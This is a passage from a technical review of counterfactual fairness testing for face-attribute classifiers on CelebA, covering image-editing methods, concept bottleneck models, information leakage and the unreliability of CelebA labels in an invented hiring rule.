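Here $X_Y$ is the part of the image that shows the true label, $X_G$ is the part that shows hair length, and d is the change in the probability of prediction y′ when one hair length replaces another. A counterfactually fair classifier ignores the parts of the image that depend on sex, so its prediction can depend only on $X_Y$ and $X_G$. The proof assumes that $X_Y$ has the same distribution for women and men with the same true label. Only hair length can then create a gap, which can't exceed the average effect of changing hair length. In the example, hair length changes the prediction for half of the people, so the limit is 50 points. The actual gap is 30 points, or 60 percent of the limit, because the share of people with long hair differs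 by 60 percentage points between women and men.

All of this assumes that sex doesn't cause hair length. Jung and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that "sex" in a photograph refers to features like a beard or an Adam's apple, which don't make hair grow longer. But social convention does lead men to wear their hair short, so if "sex" refers to the person rather than the features, a counterfactual edit should shorten the hair of many of the women. If 60 of the 80 long-haired women in the example got short hair and half of those had poor lighting, the classifier would change its answer for 30 of them and would no longer pass. Under the CelebA-CF guidelines, an edit may change a person's makeup, which is also a matter of convention, but hair length is not on the list of features that may change.

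### Training a classifier to pass both

If hair length causes the problem, a classifier has to become less sensitive to it. To test this, Jung and colleagues marked 160 photographs by hand and used another editor, SDEdit, to lengthen or shorten the hair. The classifier with ordinary training changed its answer for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 20.4 percent for the one trained with counterfactual pairing. Their explanation is that sex and hair length are both shortcuts for guessing blond hair, and a classifier that can no longer use one relies more on the other.

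They chose hair length by intuition, but the appendices describe a way to look for such traits. They trained a simple classifier to predict traits from the internal features of the model trained with counterfactual pairing. The classifier predicted hair length with 65 percent accuracy, bangs with 68 percent and hats with 73 percent, so hair length may not have been the only problem.

Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), uses the classifier with ordinary training as a teacher. For each photograph x and its edited copy x′, the teacher $f^T$ produces two sets of internal features, and CKD averages them:

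$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f^T(x) + f^T(x')\big)$$

A new classifier, the student, then learns to produce t for both images. This gives the student the same features for both sexes while keeping it close to a teacher that relied less on hair length. The full version of CKD also adds the penalty from counterfactual pairing.

The table compares CKD with several alternatives on CelebA. One of them, MFD, is an existing group fairness method that makes the distributions of internal features similar for the two sexes.

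| Training | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 |
| Ordinary, with edited faces added | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| MFD | 94.4% | 4.6% | 19.0 |
| MFD, with edited faces added | 93.8% | 3.9% | 14.4 |
| CKD | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 |

CKD cut the group gap by more than two thirds and the counterfactual disparity by more than half, but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. It also reduced the share of answers that changed with hair length to 10.9 percent. When the researchers replaced the teacher with a classifier trained by counterfactual pairing, the group gap rose to 34.5 points, which supports their explanation.

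The advantage over other methods is less clear. MFD with edited faces did about as well on both measures, and its group gap varied by 4.4 points between training runs, so its 1.2-point difference from CKD means little. Jung and colleagues also conclude that group fairness methods have a minimal effect on counterfactual disparity. Their results on LFW, a second face dataset, largely support this, but on CelebA, MFD on its own cut the disparity by more than half.

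A better controlled experiment used small pictures of animals and vehicles, with two kinds of added visual noise in place of sex and hair length, so the researchers could set the correlation between the two kinds of noise exactly. Counterfactual pairing made the classifier more sensitive to the second kind of noise than ordinary training did, but only when the correlation was strong. With 80 percent of the images following the pattern, the group gap was 27.5 points after ordinary training, 33.2 after counterfactual pairing and 7.3 after CKD.

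The appendices also report that CKD had a larger group gap on the edited faces than the classifier with ordinary training, at 21.9 points against 15.9. CKD was much more accurate on those faces, at 90.1 percent against 77.2. The group gaps are uncertain because there were only 230 images to divide by sex and hair colour, but they give no sign that the improvement in group fairness carries over to edited faces.

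The low disparities also call for caution because the researchers used InstructPix2Pix with the same instructions to make both the training and the test edits. A classifier trained on such pairs could learn to ignore the marks this editor leaves, as well as the person's sex. Testing it on edits from a different program would help separate the two effects.

### When an edit changes too much

An edit that changes extra traits can make a fair classifier look biased or a biased one look worse. In the invented crowd of 1,000 applicants, attractiveness raises the hiring rate by 15 percentage points, and the 130 people whom the manager hires when nobody is attractive all wear makeup and lipstick. Suppose an editor makes everyone unattractive but also removes the makeup from half of the 130. A classifier that copies the manager's rule perfectly would then hire only 65 people, and the measured effect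 would be 21.5 points, 6.5 of them caused by the editor.

Human filtering can catch such errors, but it is expensive and limited to what people check. In CelebA-CF, reviewers discarded more than two thirds of the edits. For a similar set for the hiring test, people would need to confirm that the shape of the nose hadn't changed, but Jung and colleagues considered noses too subjective to check.

Better editors reduce unintended changes while making the edit. Diffusion models have a setting called guidance, which controls how strongly the picture follows the requested attributes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) examines attribute amplification, in which strong guidance also exaggerates unrequested attributes. The paper tests edits to Smiling, Male and Young by applying each edit and then reversing it, which should restore the original face. With ordinary guidance, the restored faces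 differed from the originals in other ways. The paper's method kept the intended edits strong and substantially reduced the unintended ones.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds causal control over attributes to existing text-to-image models and compares the result with three other recent editors on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the dataset. To check whether an edit worked, it runs classifiers for smiling and eyeglasses on the new image. This is practical for thousands of images, but the edited images may later be used to test another classifier. If both classifiers associate smiles with high cheekbones, an editor that raises the cheekbones could pass the check and then produce a misleading fairness result.

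### A causal mask learned from CelebA

Another way to contain an edit is to prevent the editor from changing most of the face. *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing* (Tan, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026) does this with FaCER, an editor that combines a neural network with an explicit causal graph. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm learns the graph from CelebA's labels, marking some connections as direct causes and others as possible results of a hidden common cause.

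FaCER generates two versions of the target edit, one with strong guidance and one with weak, and finds the pixels where they differ noticeably. It keeps only the pixels in regions belonging to direct causes of the target attribute. A diffusion model then repaints this area and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. Edits to smiling changed an average of 1.63 attributes, compared with 2.94 for ACE, a leading earlier method. Edits to age changed an average of 1.92, compared with 3.20 for ACE. A face recognition program still matched the edited face to the original in more than 99 percent of cases.

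The smaller edits are an improvement, but the evidence that the causal graph produced them is weak. Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to causal knowledge because their method performs the same as ACE when the graph is removed. But their method without the graph is ACE, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a correct graph from that of repainting a smaller area. A mask based on a scrambled graph would have been a better control.

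The graph is also unstable. When the researchers relearned it from 500 random resamples of the data, Gray Hair appeared as a cause of Young in 28 percent of them, and High Cheekbones as a cause of Smiling in 30 percent. Tan and colleagues think this instability accurately reflects how little can be determined from the labels. A different sample could therefore easily have led to a different mask for the fairness test.

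Even if FaCER's graph were stable, its arrow from Gray Hair to Young would point the wrong way. Ageing turns hair grey, so Dash and colleagues drew the arrow from Young to Gray Hair. FaCER repaints the causes of the target attribute, whereas a do-intervention on the target would leave them unchanged. Changing the hair to make someone look older is therefore reasonable only because the learned arrow is backwards. The paper also contradicts itself about the edit for age. According to one passage, the mask covered the regions for eyeglasses and a double chin, but according to another, FaCER left the chin alone and changed the hair.

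Tan and colleagues report that their edits reduce bias, but the differences are small and one of their measures got worse. Disparate impact is the ratio of two groups' rates of positive predictions, so 1 means equal treatment. For age and high cheekbones, it rose from 2.37 with ACE to 2.52 with FaCER. The researchers count this as an improvement, although 2.52 is further from 1. Their other measure, the difference between the two rates, improved for this pair, from 0.019 to 0.011.

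### Editing only the face in a workplace photograph

Recent commercial image editors can change a face while leaving a complicated scene almost untouched. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana Pro to test models that answer questions about images. They took 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations, and made ten versions of each, one for every combination of five racial categories and two genders. Clothes, background, pose and lighting stayed the same. The intended race and gender were both recognisable in 97.9 percent of the 480 images.

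The tested models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. In one task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and had to choose who appeared to earn more, who appeared better educated, or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Each question had 2,160 pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. They excluded 19.2 percent of the comparisons because of inconsistent choices or refusals.

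The models tended to choose men when asked who earned more and women when asked whom they would rather approach. On income, several rarely chose Black women, whichever face appeared alongside. A model's bias could therefore change direction from one question to the next, and a test using a single invented decision, such as casting a film role, would not have shown this.

Every image in these comparisons is edited, so traces of editing are less likely to bias the comparison than when a tester compares an edited image with an original. The patterns in a related multiple-choice task also stayed broadly the same when Chen and colleagues used other image editors. But because the body and clothes stay fixed, some edits put a man's face on a woman's body or the reverse. The researchers checked that such mismatches and small changes of expression did not explain their main results. They also chose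 a counterfactual in which a person of another gender would have come to work in exactly the same clothes.

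## What the image can still tell the classifier after an intervention

C2BM's score of 0.0 means that switching the Attractive concept no longer changes the hiring decision once a tester has fixed Qualified. But the test does not change the photograph, which still shows whether the applicant is attractive. If the model can respond to an attractive face without using the Attractive concept, it can score 0.0 and still favour attractive applicants.

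Researchers call this leakage: image information that influences the decision beyond what the concept values state. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let $C_i$ be the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's internal representation of it, and Y the decision. Task leakage means that the representation contains more information about the decision than the label does:

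$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Inter-concept leakage means that it contains more information about another concept than the label does, $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$.

### How image information gets past the concepts

The simplest way for information about an attribute to get past an intervention is through another attribute's soft score. A basic CBM usually passes its second stage a probability for each attribute instead of a yes or no. Suppose it gives Pointy Nose a score of 0.9 for attractive faces with pointy noses, 0.7 for other faces with pointy noses, and less than 0.5 for everyone else. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies every nose correctly. But if the second stage selects only applicants who score above 0.8, it will select only the attractive ones with pointy noses. If a tester sets Attractive to 0 for one of these applicants, the nose score stays at 0.9 and the decision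 doesn't change.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training goal, which requires each representation to predict its concept but not to exclude anything else. In the worst case, a single concept's representation could encode the whole image and still meet the goal. They propose a penalty that pulls the representation towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, so that the second stage receives nearly the same input for all pointy noses. An older remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1.

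Embeddings have more room for extra information because they are lists of numbers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a task leakage of 0.098 for the concept embedding model (CEM) and 0.052 for the basic CBM, based on one training run per model. Setting a concept in a CEM swaps its "present" vector for its "absent" one, or the reverse. The model computes both vectors from the photograph, so the swap doesn't remove what they contain about the rest of the face. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that CEMs with severe leakage can respond well to expert corrections, so a good response doesn't rule leakage out.

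Some models also give the second stage a separate set of numbers taken directly from the image. C2BM does something similar by computing its weights from an embedding of the photograph. De Felice and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the embeddings "propagate residual information from the input" when the concepts are insufficient.

An experiment with C2BM shows how much information a model can still get from its input. The models had to predict shortness of breath in a small network of lung disease variables, with every concept except smoking removed. The linear CBM's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 56.0 percent, while C2BM's fell only from 71.4 to 70.8 percent. A standard network without concepts scored 71.0 percent. C2BM must have obtained most of the missing information from the input, which in this experiment was a list of noisy numbers rather than a photograph.

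A model benefits less from this in the hiring scenario, because the true values of Qualified and Pointy Nose fully determine the decision. But the model only has uncertain predictions of those values, so other clues in the photograph can still improve its accuracy.

### Two models with the same score of zero

Faces C and D from the hiring table both have pointy noses and wear no makeup or lipstick. C is attractive, so the manager hires C and rejects D. C2BM multiplies the values of Qualified and Pointy Nose by their weights and turns the sum, z, into a chance of being hired. This example assumes that the chance is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and that both of the invented models below predict Qualified and Pointy Nose perfectly.

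| Model | Face | Weight on Qualified | Weight on Pointy Nose | Chance of hire, no intervention | Qualified fixed at 1 | Attractive switched as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | 6 | −3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| First | D | 6 | −3 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Second | C | 2 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Second | D | 1 | −3 | 5% | 12% | 12% |

The sum has no constant term, so the −3 serves as a low starting score that Qualified has to overcome.

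Both models reproduce the manager's decisions equally well, and in both the Attractive concept has an effect of exactly zero after the block. In the first model, the intervention works as intended and gives D the same chance as C. In the second, D still has only a 12 percent chance, 83 points below C's. D's Qualified value, nose and makeup now match C's, so the remaining gap comes from the weights, which the model computed from two different photographs.

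These models would be hard to tell apart through training. D's true value for Qualified is 0, so the weight on Qualified is multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the prediction. Training examples of faces like D therefore provide almost no information about what their weight on Qualified should be. The network has to generalise from other faces, and a tester who sets D's Qualified to 1 is relying on that generalisation.

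De Felice and colleagues use an even more extreme case to prove that C2BM can approximate any function of the image, whatever its graph. When a variable has several parents, the proof sets all but one of their weights to zero. For the hiring decision, that could mean a weight of 0 on Qualified and a weight on Pointy Nose that is positive for applicants the manager likes and negative for the others. Provided the nose value isn't zero, such a model could copy the manager closely, and fixing Qualified would not change the decision. For fairness, this means the graph restricts which concept values can affect the decision, but not which information in the photograph can.

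This problem is easy to miss in the structural causal model behind C2BM because the model treats the embeddings as background factors. By assumption, John's seriousness and diligence did not depend on his gender, so it made sense to keep them fixed. But an embedding of a person's photograph may well contain information about their attractiveness, in which case keeping it fixed preserves part of the trait that the tester meant to change.

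Nobody has shown that the trained C2BM behaves like the second model, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. In the experiment with coloured digits, C2BM clearly used its concept values. But the published hiring test never compares two photographs, so it could not have detected the difference.

If Attractive has a much smaller effect before the block than it has in the rule, that would be a first hint that the classifier relies partly on the photograph. In the first model, switching Attractive moves C from 95 to 5 percent and D from 5 to 95, if Qualified follows the rule. In the second, C falls only to 73 percent and D rises only to 12.

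### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too quick to treat leakage as a defect. Real concept sets usually omit something important, and a model restricted to them predicts badly. On the bird photographs, a CBM with only 22 concepts, trained to avoid leakage, was 47.6 percent accurate. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values was 73.3 percent accurate and recognised the concepts about equally well. It also responded better to corrections, after training that rewarded accurate answers when every concept had its true value.

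Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra values supply the information about the decision that the concepts lack, and if each concept's own information stays in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately leaves fairness out of the argument, treating biased shortcuts as a real concern but one that affects neural networks in general.

But in a fairness test, the first condition can require what the tester wants to prevent. Suppose an employer's past decisions favoured attractive people and the concept set doesn't include attractiveness. The missing information about the decision is then the employer's taste. A model that recovers it from the photograph predicts better and meets the condition, but it also reproduces the discrimination.

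*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing a wrong concept value with the true one can increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. The intervention changes the concept but leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. The model may have learned to use the two together, including when errors in one usually accompany errors in the other, and the correction creates a combination it has never seen.

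In a test on bird images, 50 concepts were corrected one at a time in 512 random orders. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2 percent of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for harmful steps reduced this to 51.4 percent. The harmful effects were mostly small, but these corrections used true values, whereas a fairness test uses false ones.

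### Gender bias in a concept model of everyday activities

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts reduce bias in practice. They used ImSitu, a dataset of everyday activities such as frying and pedalling, and kept 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 of them. The photographs were balanced by gender overall, but within an activity the more common gender made up 61.5 percent on average.

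A language model proposed the concepts, mostly objects and places such as "a stove" or "a kitchen". CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then scored how well each concept fitted each photograph. Few concepts concerned gender, so one might expect the classifier to lose most of its information about gender.

The researchers measured bias amplification, which is the gender information that the classifier's particular mistakes add. They first measured how well a person's gender can be guessed from the activity the classifier predicts. They then added random errors to the true activity labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions, and measured how well gender can be guessed from those. Bias amplification is the first figure minus the second.

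| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Standard network, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Ordinary CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Ordinary CBM, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| CBM with top-k filter, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary CBM reduced bias amplification by only half a point. Tong and colleagues suspect leakage, which could happen when hundreds of weak concept scores form a pattern that affects the prediction, even though each score means little by itself. In their example of a person frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The strongest were sensible, including a stove, a kitchen and an oven, but the weakest 307 together counted for about as much as the top eight. When the researchers kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from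 "frying" to "cooking".

The top-k filter targets this pattern by keeping the k highest concept scores for each image and setting the others to zero, and it doesn't need gender labels. With k = 30, accuracy was 37.5 percent, compared with about 12 percent for a model that reached a similar number of concepts by shrinking its weights. The version in the table was more accurate and slightly less biased than the ordinary CBM.

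**Removing biased concepts** worked poorly. To find candidates, the researchers trained the model to predict gender and looked at which concepts it relied on. These included neckties and blouses, but also clay, a mat and a goal. They also had a language model rate the concepts for bias and removed the 46 it rated most biased, but after retraining, the classifier was no fairer. They attribute this to the classifier learning to get gender information from the remaining concepts. Setting the removed concepts to zero without retraining reduced bias amplification by at most 0.5 points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

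**Adversarial training** adds a second network that is trained to predict gender from the classifier's output, while the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder. It lowered bias amplification by about 1.5 points in every model. Combined with the top-k filter, it produced the paper's best result, a 28 percent reduction relative to the standard network. Relative to a standard network with the same adversarial training, the reduction is about 13 percent, which is a better estimate of what the concepts and the filter contributed.

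These results don't carry over directly to CelebA. CLIP's scores are continuous and noisy, whereas people labelled CelebA's attributes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports strong leakage in a model that learns its concepts without human labels. Bias amplification is also a comparison between groups, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person's gender changed. Still, the failed retraining is a warning for an employer who deletes Attractive from a hiring model and trains it again.

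### When models that fit the same data must agree

Even without leakage, data may not determine what a classifier would have predicted for a different face. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim) calls a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type that match on all the observed data also give the same answer to that question.

Hwang and colleagues ask whether a classifier that labels a smiling man with high cheekbones attractive would still do so if he hadn't smiled. Suppose everyone who smiles in the dataset is at a party, and nobody else is. A black box that responds to the smile and one that responds to the party in the background would then label every photograph identically. But if the man had stayed at the party without smiling, the first would no longer label him attractive and the second still would. Hwang and colleagues prove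 that the same problem arises for any trait, whatever the causal graph.

Working from concepts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a classifier labels people attractive if they smile or have high cheekbones, and smiling affects how high the cheekbones look. In the data, 60 percent of smiling people and 30 percent of the others have high cheekbones. To tell whether the classifier would still label a smiling man with high cheekbones attractive if he weren't smiling, a tester needs to know whether his cheekbones would still be high without the smile.

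- If a person's cheekbones when smiling are unrelated to their cheekbones when not smiling, the chance is 30 percent. The paper prints 0.2 here, but its equations give 0.3.
- If smiling can only raise the cheekbones, everyone who has high cheekbones without smiling also has them when smiling. The chance is then 30 out of 60, or 50 percent.

Both stories fit the data perfectly, so the classifier's answer to the question remains open.

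Hwang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears exactly when a concept model uses only the traits changed in the question and traits that those don't affect. For the question about smiling, a classifier that uses smiling and gender meets this condition, but one that also uses cheekbones doesn't. Adding traits usually makes a model more accurate, but it can only reduce the number of questions the model can answer.

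Any model that combines concepts with the image also fails, including C2BM, because its weights come from the photograph. Photographs, labels and predictions alone therefore can't establish what C2BM would have decided if the applicant had looked different. Its score of 0.0 is still a correct description of what happens when a tester switches a value and keeps the photograph.

The theorem is strict because it allows for hidden causes that affect both the traits and the image, so a tester who knows more can sometimes answer more. For example, a model that uses Qualified would normally fail because Qualified depends on Attractive. In the hiring scenario, the written rule defines exactly how Qualified changes, so that ambiguity is gone.

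The best experimental support comes from artificial images of coloured digits with a bar at the top, where the digit influenced the bar. The model that used all three features was the most accurate, but estimates of what it would predict for a different digit were far off. The estimates were correct for a model that used only digit and colour. On CelebA, where the correct answers are unknown, the classifier that used smiling and gender consistently rated people as more attractive when they smiled. Hwang and colleagues note that this agrees with common sense, but the classifier's final step was linear, so switching the smile had to move every face's score in the same direction.

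### Measuring leakage on faces

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) assesses concept quality on three datasets, including CelebA. There, concept models trained on the judgements of vision-language models classify celebrities as male or female. The paper's example of leakage is a concept named "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps to identify men.

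The leakage score begins with the concepts least correlated with the answer. One simple classifier predicts the answer from the true labels of those concepts, and another from the model's own predictions of them. If the second does better, the predictions contain information that the labels don't. The researchers repeat this with more and more concepts and average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero. They found that a model's accuracy was not strongly related to the quality of its concepts.

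In the hiring test, this score could show whether the prediction for Smiling contained hints about who gets the job. But it would miss information in C2BM's weights because it examines only the concept predictions. The same limitation appears in *Measuring What Matters*, where a model called ECBM had almost no measured leakage (0.0017) because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another measure, validated it mainly on synthetic data, and left it for others to apply to real datasets.

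*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test of the whole classifier in which the researcher shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. If the model still predicts the answers well, it must be getting them from the image without relying on the concepts. C2BM could do this in principle, since its weights can approximate the decision without meaningful concepts. The test would show how much the model can bypass its concepts when they are useless, but not how much it bypasses them when they are informative.

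### Changing the concept and the photograph together

None of these leakage studies combines a concept intervention with edited pairs of faces. Doing both would test directly whether an attractive face still has an advantage after the block. Let x be a photograph and x′ an edited version that changes the person's attractiveness but not their nose. The tester runs both through C2BM with Qualified fixed at 1 and measures the average difference in the chance of hire, f:

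$$R = E\big[\,|f(x';\, do(Q=1)) - f(x;\, do(Q=1))|\,\big]$$

The absolute value bars prevent gains and losses from cancelling. A second average without them would show which way the decisions move. If an edit turned face D into face C, the difference would be 0 in the first invented model and 83 points in the second, even though both score 0.0 on the published test.

A nonzero result may arise because the edit changed the predicted nose score or because it changed the weights. Holding Pointy Nose fixed as well separates these two causes.

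| Values the tester fixes | What the tester changes | What a nonzero result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The Attractive concept | The graph has another path to the decision |
| Qualified | The photograph | The image affects the decision through the nose score or the weights |
| Qualified and Pointy Nose | The photograph | The image affects the decision through the weights |

The last row suggests a check that needs no image editing. A tester can set Qualified and Pointy Nose to 1 for every real photograph in the test set. Under the manager's rule, all of these people get the job, so any differences in their predicted chances must come from the photographs. If the chances are higher for faces labelled Attractive, the model's weights respond to attractiveness or something that accompanies it, and only the edited pairs could help determine which.

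The edited pairs need their own controls. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) found that the internal representations of CEMs and some other leaky models drift when the input differs from the training data, and De Felice and colleagues list the same risk for C2BM's embeddings. An edited face might therefore change the decision just because it differs from the training data. The redrawn originals and brightened images that Dash and colleagues used would help rule this out. A basic CBM with all its concepts fixed is a useful check on the code, because its second stage then receives identical inputs and the difference between its outputs must be exactly zero.

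## How far CelebA's labels can be trusted

The Should be Hired attribute follows exactly from CelebA's recorded labels, but it doesn't always describe the faces correctly, because it inherits every error the labellers made.

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found no account of the procedure the labelling company used for CelebA and no estimate of its accuracy. Park and He add that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how they settled ambiguous cases. It is unclear whether one worker assigned all forty labels for a face, or whether the workers had written definitions of attributes such as "pointy nose".

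### What the audits found

Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimated that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has forty labels, so even a low error rate per label could produce this result. If errors were independent, 1 percent would be enough, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.33. They also concluded that classifiers perform badly on many attributes because the labels are poor, not because the attributes are hard to predict.

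In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimate that over 30,000 CelebA images, or about 15 percent, are mislabeled. Their method uses a trained classifier to find suspicious labels, so it probably misses mistakes consistent enough for a classifier to learn.

For the hiring rule, the errors in four labels matter more than the total. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images for all forty attributes. The two agreed on at least 95 percent of the images for only twelve attributes. They disagreed about eyeglasses in just three images, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head, which a written definition would have settled. They disagreed about High Cheekbones in 512 images and Pointy Nose in 490, which Wu and colleagues call essentially random. The labeling may be somewhat better than random,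 because two people who ranked every nose in the same order would still disagree about 49 percent of the images if one called 20 percent of noses pointy and the other 69 percent.

Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that are copies of the same photo, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. Perfectly consistent labels would match within each pair. To compare common and rare attributes, they divided each attribute's number of mismatches by the number that random labelling would produce if it marked the attribute as present equally often. A score of 0 means the labels are perfectly consistent, and 1 means they are no more consistent than chance.

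These two experiments measure consistency, but Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tried to measure correctness in *MAAD-Face*. For each attribute, human evaluators relabeled 50 faces that CelebA labels "yes" and 50 that it labels "no". The last two columns of the table are derived from the accuracy and precision the paper reports.

| Label | Two annotators disagreed | Duplicates had different labels | Inconsistency (1 = chance) | "Yes" labels rejected by evaluators | "No" labels rejected by evaluators |
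|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointy Nose | 49.0% | 17.0% | 0.425 | 6% | 28% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% | 0.193 | 26% | 12% |
| Heavy Makeup | 18.1% | 4.9% | 0.103 | 8% | 12% |
| Wearing Lipstick | 13.3% | 3.1% | 0.063 | 10% | 8% |
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.005 | 0% | 0% |

Pointy Nose, the role's only legitimate requirement, is the least consistently labelled facial attribute in the duplicates. The evaluators agreed with nearly all of CelebA's "yes" labels, but they also saw pointy noses on many of the faces labelled "no". About 28 percent of the duplicate images are labelled "yes", but if the evaluators' rates held throughout, they would call about 46 percent of noses pointy.

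Terhörst and colleagues warn that their results reflect three people's opinions and are only indicators. The samples are also small. The 28 percent figure comes from 14 of 50 faces, so the rate in the whole dataset could plausibly be from 17 to 42 percent.

Switching to LFWA, a popular alternative to CelebA, may not avoid the problem. Lingenfelter and Hand (2021) point out in *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models* that the same group labelled both datasets in the same way. They also found that almost all of CelebA's labels are inconsistent between photographs of the same person.

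### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Consistent labels can still be wrong, as Mouth Slightly Open shows. The two annotators disagreed about it in only 17 of 1,000 images, and only 3.5 percent of the duplicate pairs had different labels. Yet when Wu and colleagues had two people agree on the correct label for a larger sample, 20.9 percent of CelebA's "no" labels were wrong, compared with 1.6 percent of its "yes" labels. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) classes the attribute as subjective for this reason, despite the high agreement.

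Wu and colleagues then corrected this label for the whole dataset, partly by hand and partly with classifiers whose output they checked. The share of faces labelled as having an open mouth rose from 48 to 63 percent. Four networks trained and tested on the original labels were about 94 percent accurate, but networks trained the same way and tested on the corrected labels were only 85 to 86 percent accurate. The networks had learned what the labelling company counted as an open mouth, and testing on the original labels could not reveal this because they contained the same mistakes. C2BM's accuracy of 74.7 percent on this attribute has the same limitation if De Felice and colleagues used the original labels.

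The corrected labels have been useful for testing methods that compensate for biased labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses logical rules to describe how labels may have become biased and accounts for this during training, which improved predictions of the corrected Mouth Slightly Open label. Training directly on the corrected labels, which the researchers treated as the upper limit, raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 10.18 percent.

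Wu and colleagues published no corrections for the four labels in the hiring rule, and their error estimates cover only the twelve attributes that people label consistently. Automated relabelling would help most with attributes that are easier to label. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) notes that vision-language models can agree closely with people about objective CelebA attributes, such as whether someone is wearing eyeglasses. People hardly agree with each other about Pointy Nose, so a model has almost no consensus to match.

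MAAD-Face uses classifiers trained on CelebA and another dataset to label 3.3 million other photographs. It leaves a label blank when the classifier isn't confident or the labels conflict, which happens for about 20 percent of labels. The evaluators accepted every Attractive label they checked in MAAD-Face, compared with 81 percent in CelebA, probably largely because the doubtful faces had no label. A hiring test limited to such clear cases would have cleaner labels but wouldn't measure how a classifier treats borderline applicants.

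### How errors pass through the hiring rule

An AND and an OR treat errors differently. Suppose that two labels are both recorded as "yes", that each is wrong with probability x and y, and that the errors are independent. Then

$$\Pr[\text{AND is wrong}] = 1 - (1-x)(1-y) \qquad\qquad \Pr[\text{OR is wrong}] = xy$$

When both labels are recorded as "yes", a single wrong label makes their AND wrong, while their OR is wrong only if both labels are. AND and OR switch roles when both labels are recorded as "no".

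Face A from the hiring table is recorded as having heavy makeup, lipstick, attractiveness and a pointy nose. Using the evaluators' rates as error rates:

1. Heavy Makeup is wrong 8 percent of the time and Wearing Lipstick 10 percent, so "Heavy Makeup AND Wearing Lipstick" is wrong 17 percent of the time.
2. Attractive is wrong 26 percent of the time. Qualified is an OR of the two, so it is wrong only 0.172 × 0.26 = 4.5 percent of the time.
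3. Pointy Nose is wrong 6 percent of the time. Should be Hired requires both this and Qualified, so it is wrong 10 percent of the time.

The OR makes Qualified more reliable than any of the labels it combines, but the final AND removes part of that gain. The other faces are less protected from label errors.

| Face | Labels recorded as "yes" | Recorded decision | Chance that the decision is wrong |
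|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makeup, lipstick, attractive, pointy nose | hire | 10% |
| B | Makeup, lipstick, pointy nose | hire | 20% |
| C | Attractive, pointy nose | hire | 30% |
| D | Pointy nose | reject | 12% |
| F | Makeup, lipstick, attractive | reject | 27% |

C does worst because C qualifies only through Attractive, and a "yes" for Attractive is less reliable than a "yes" for any of the other three labels. Label errors are therefore most common among hires like C, whose jobs depend on attractiveness and who matter most to the fairness test.

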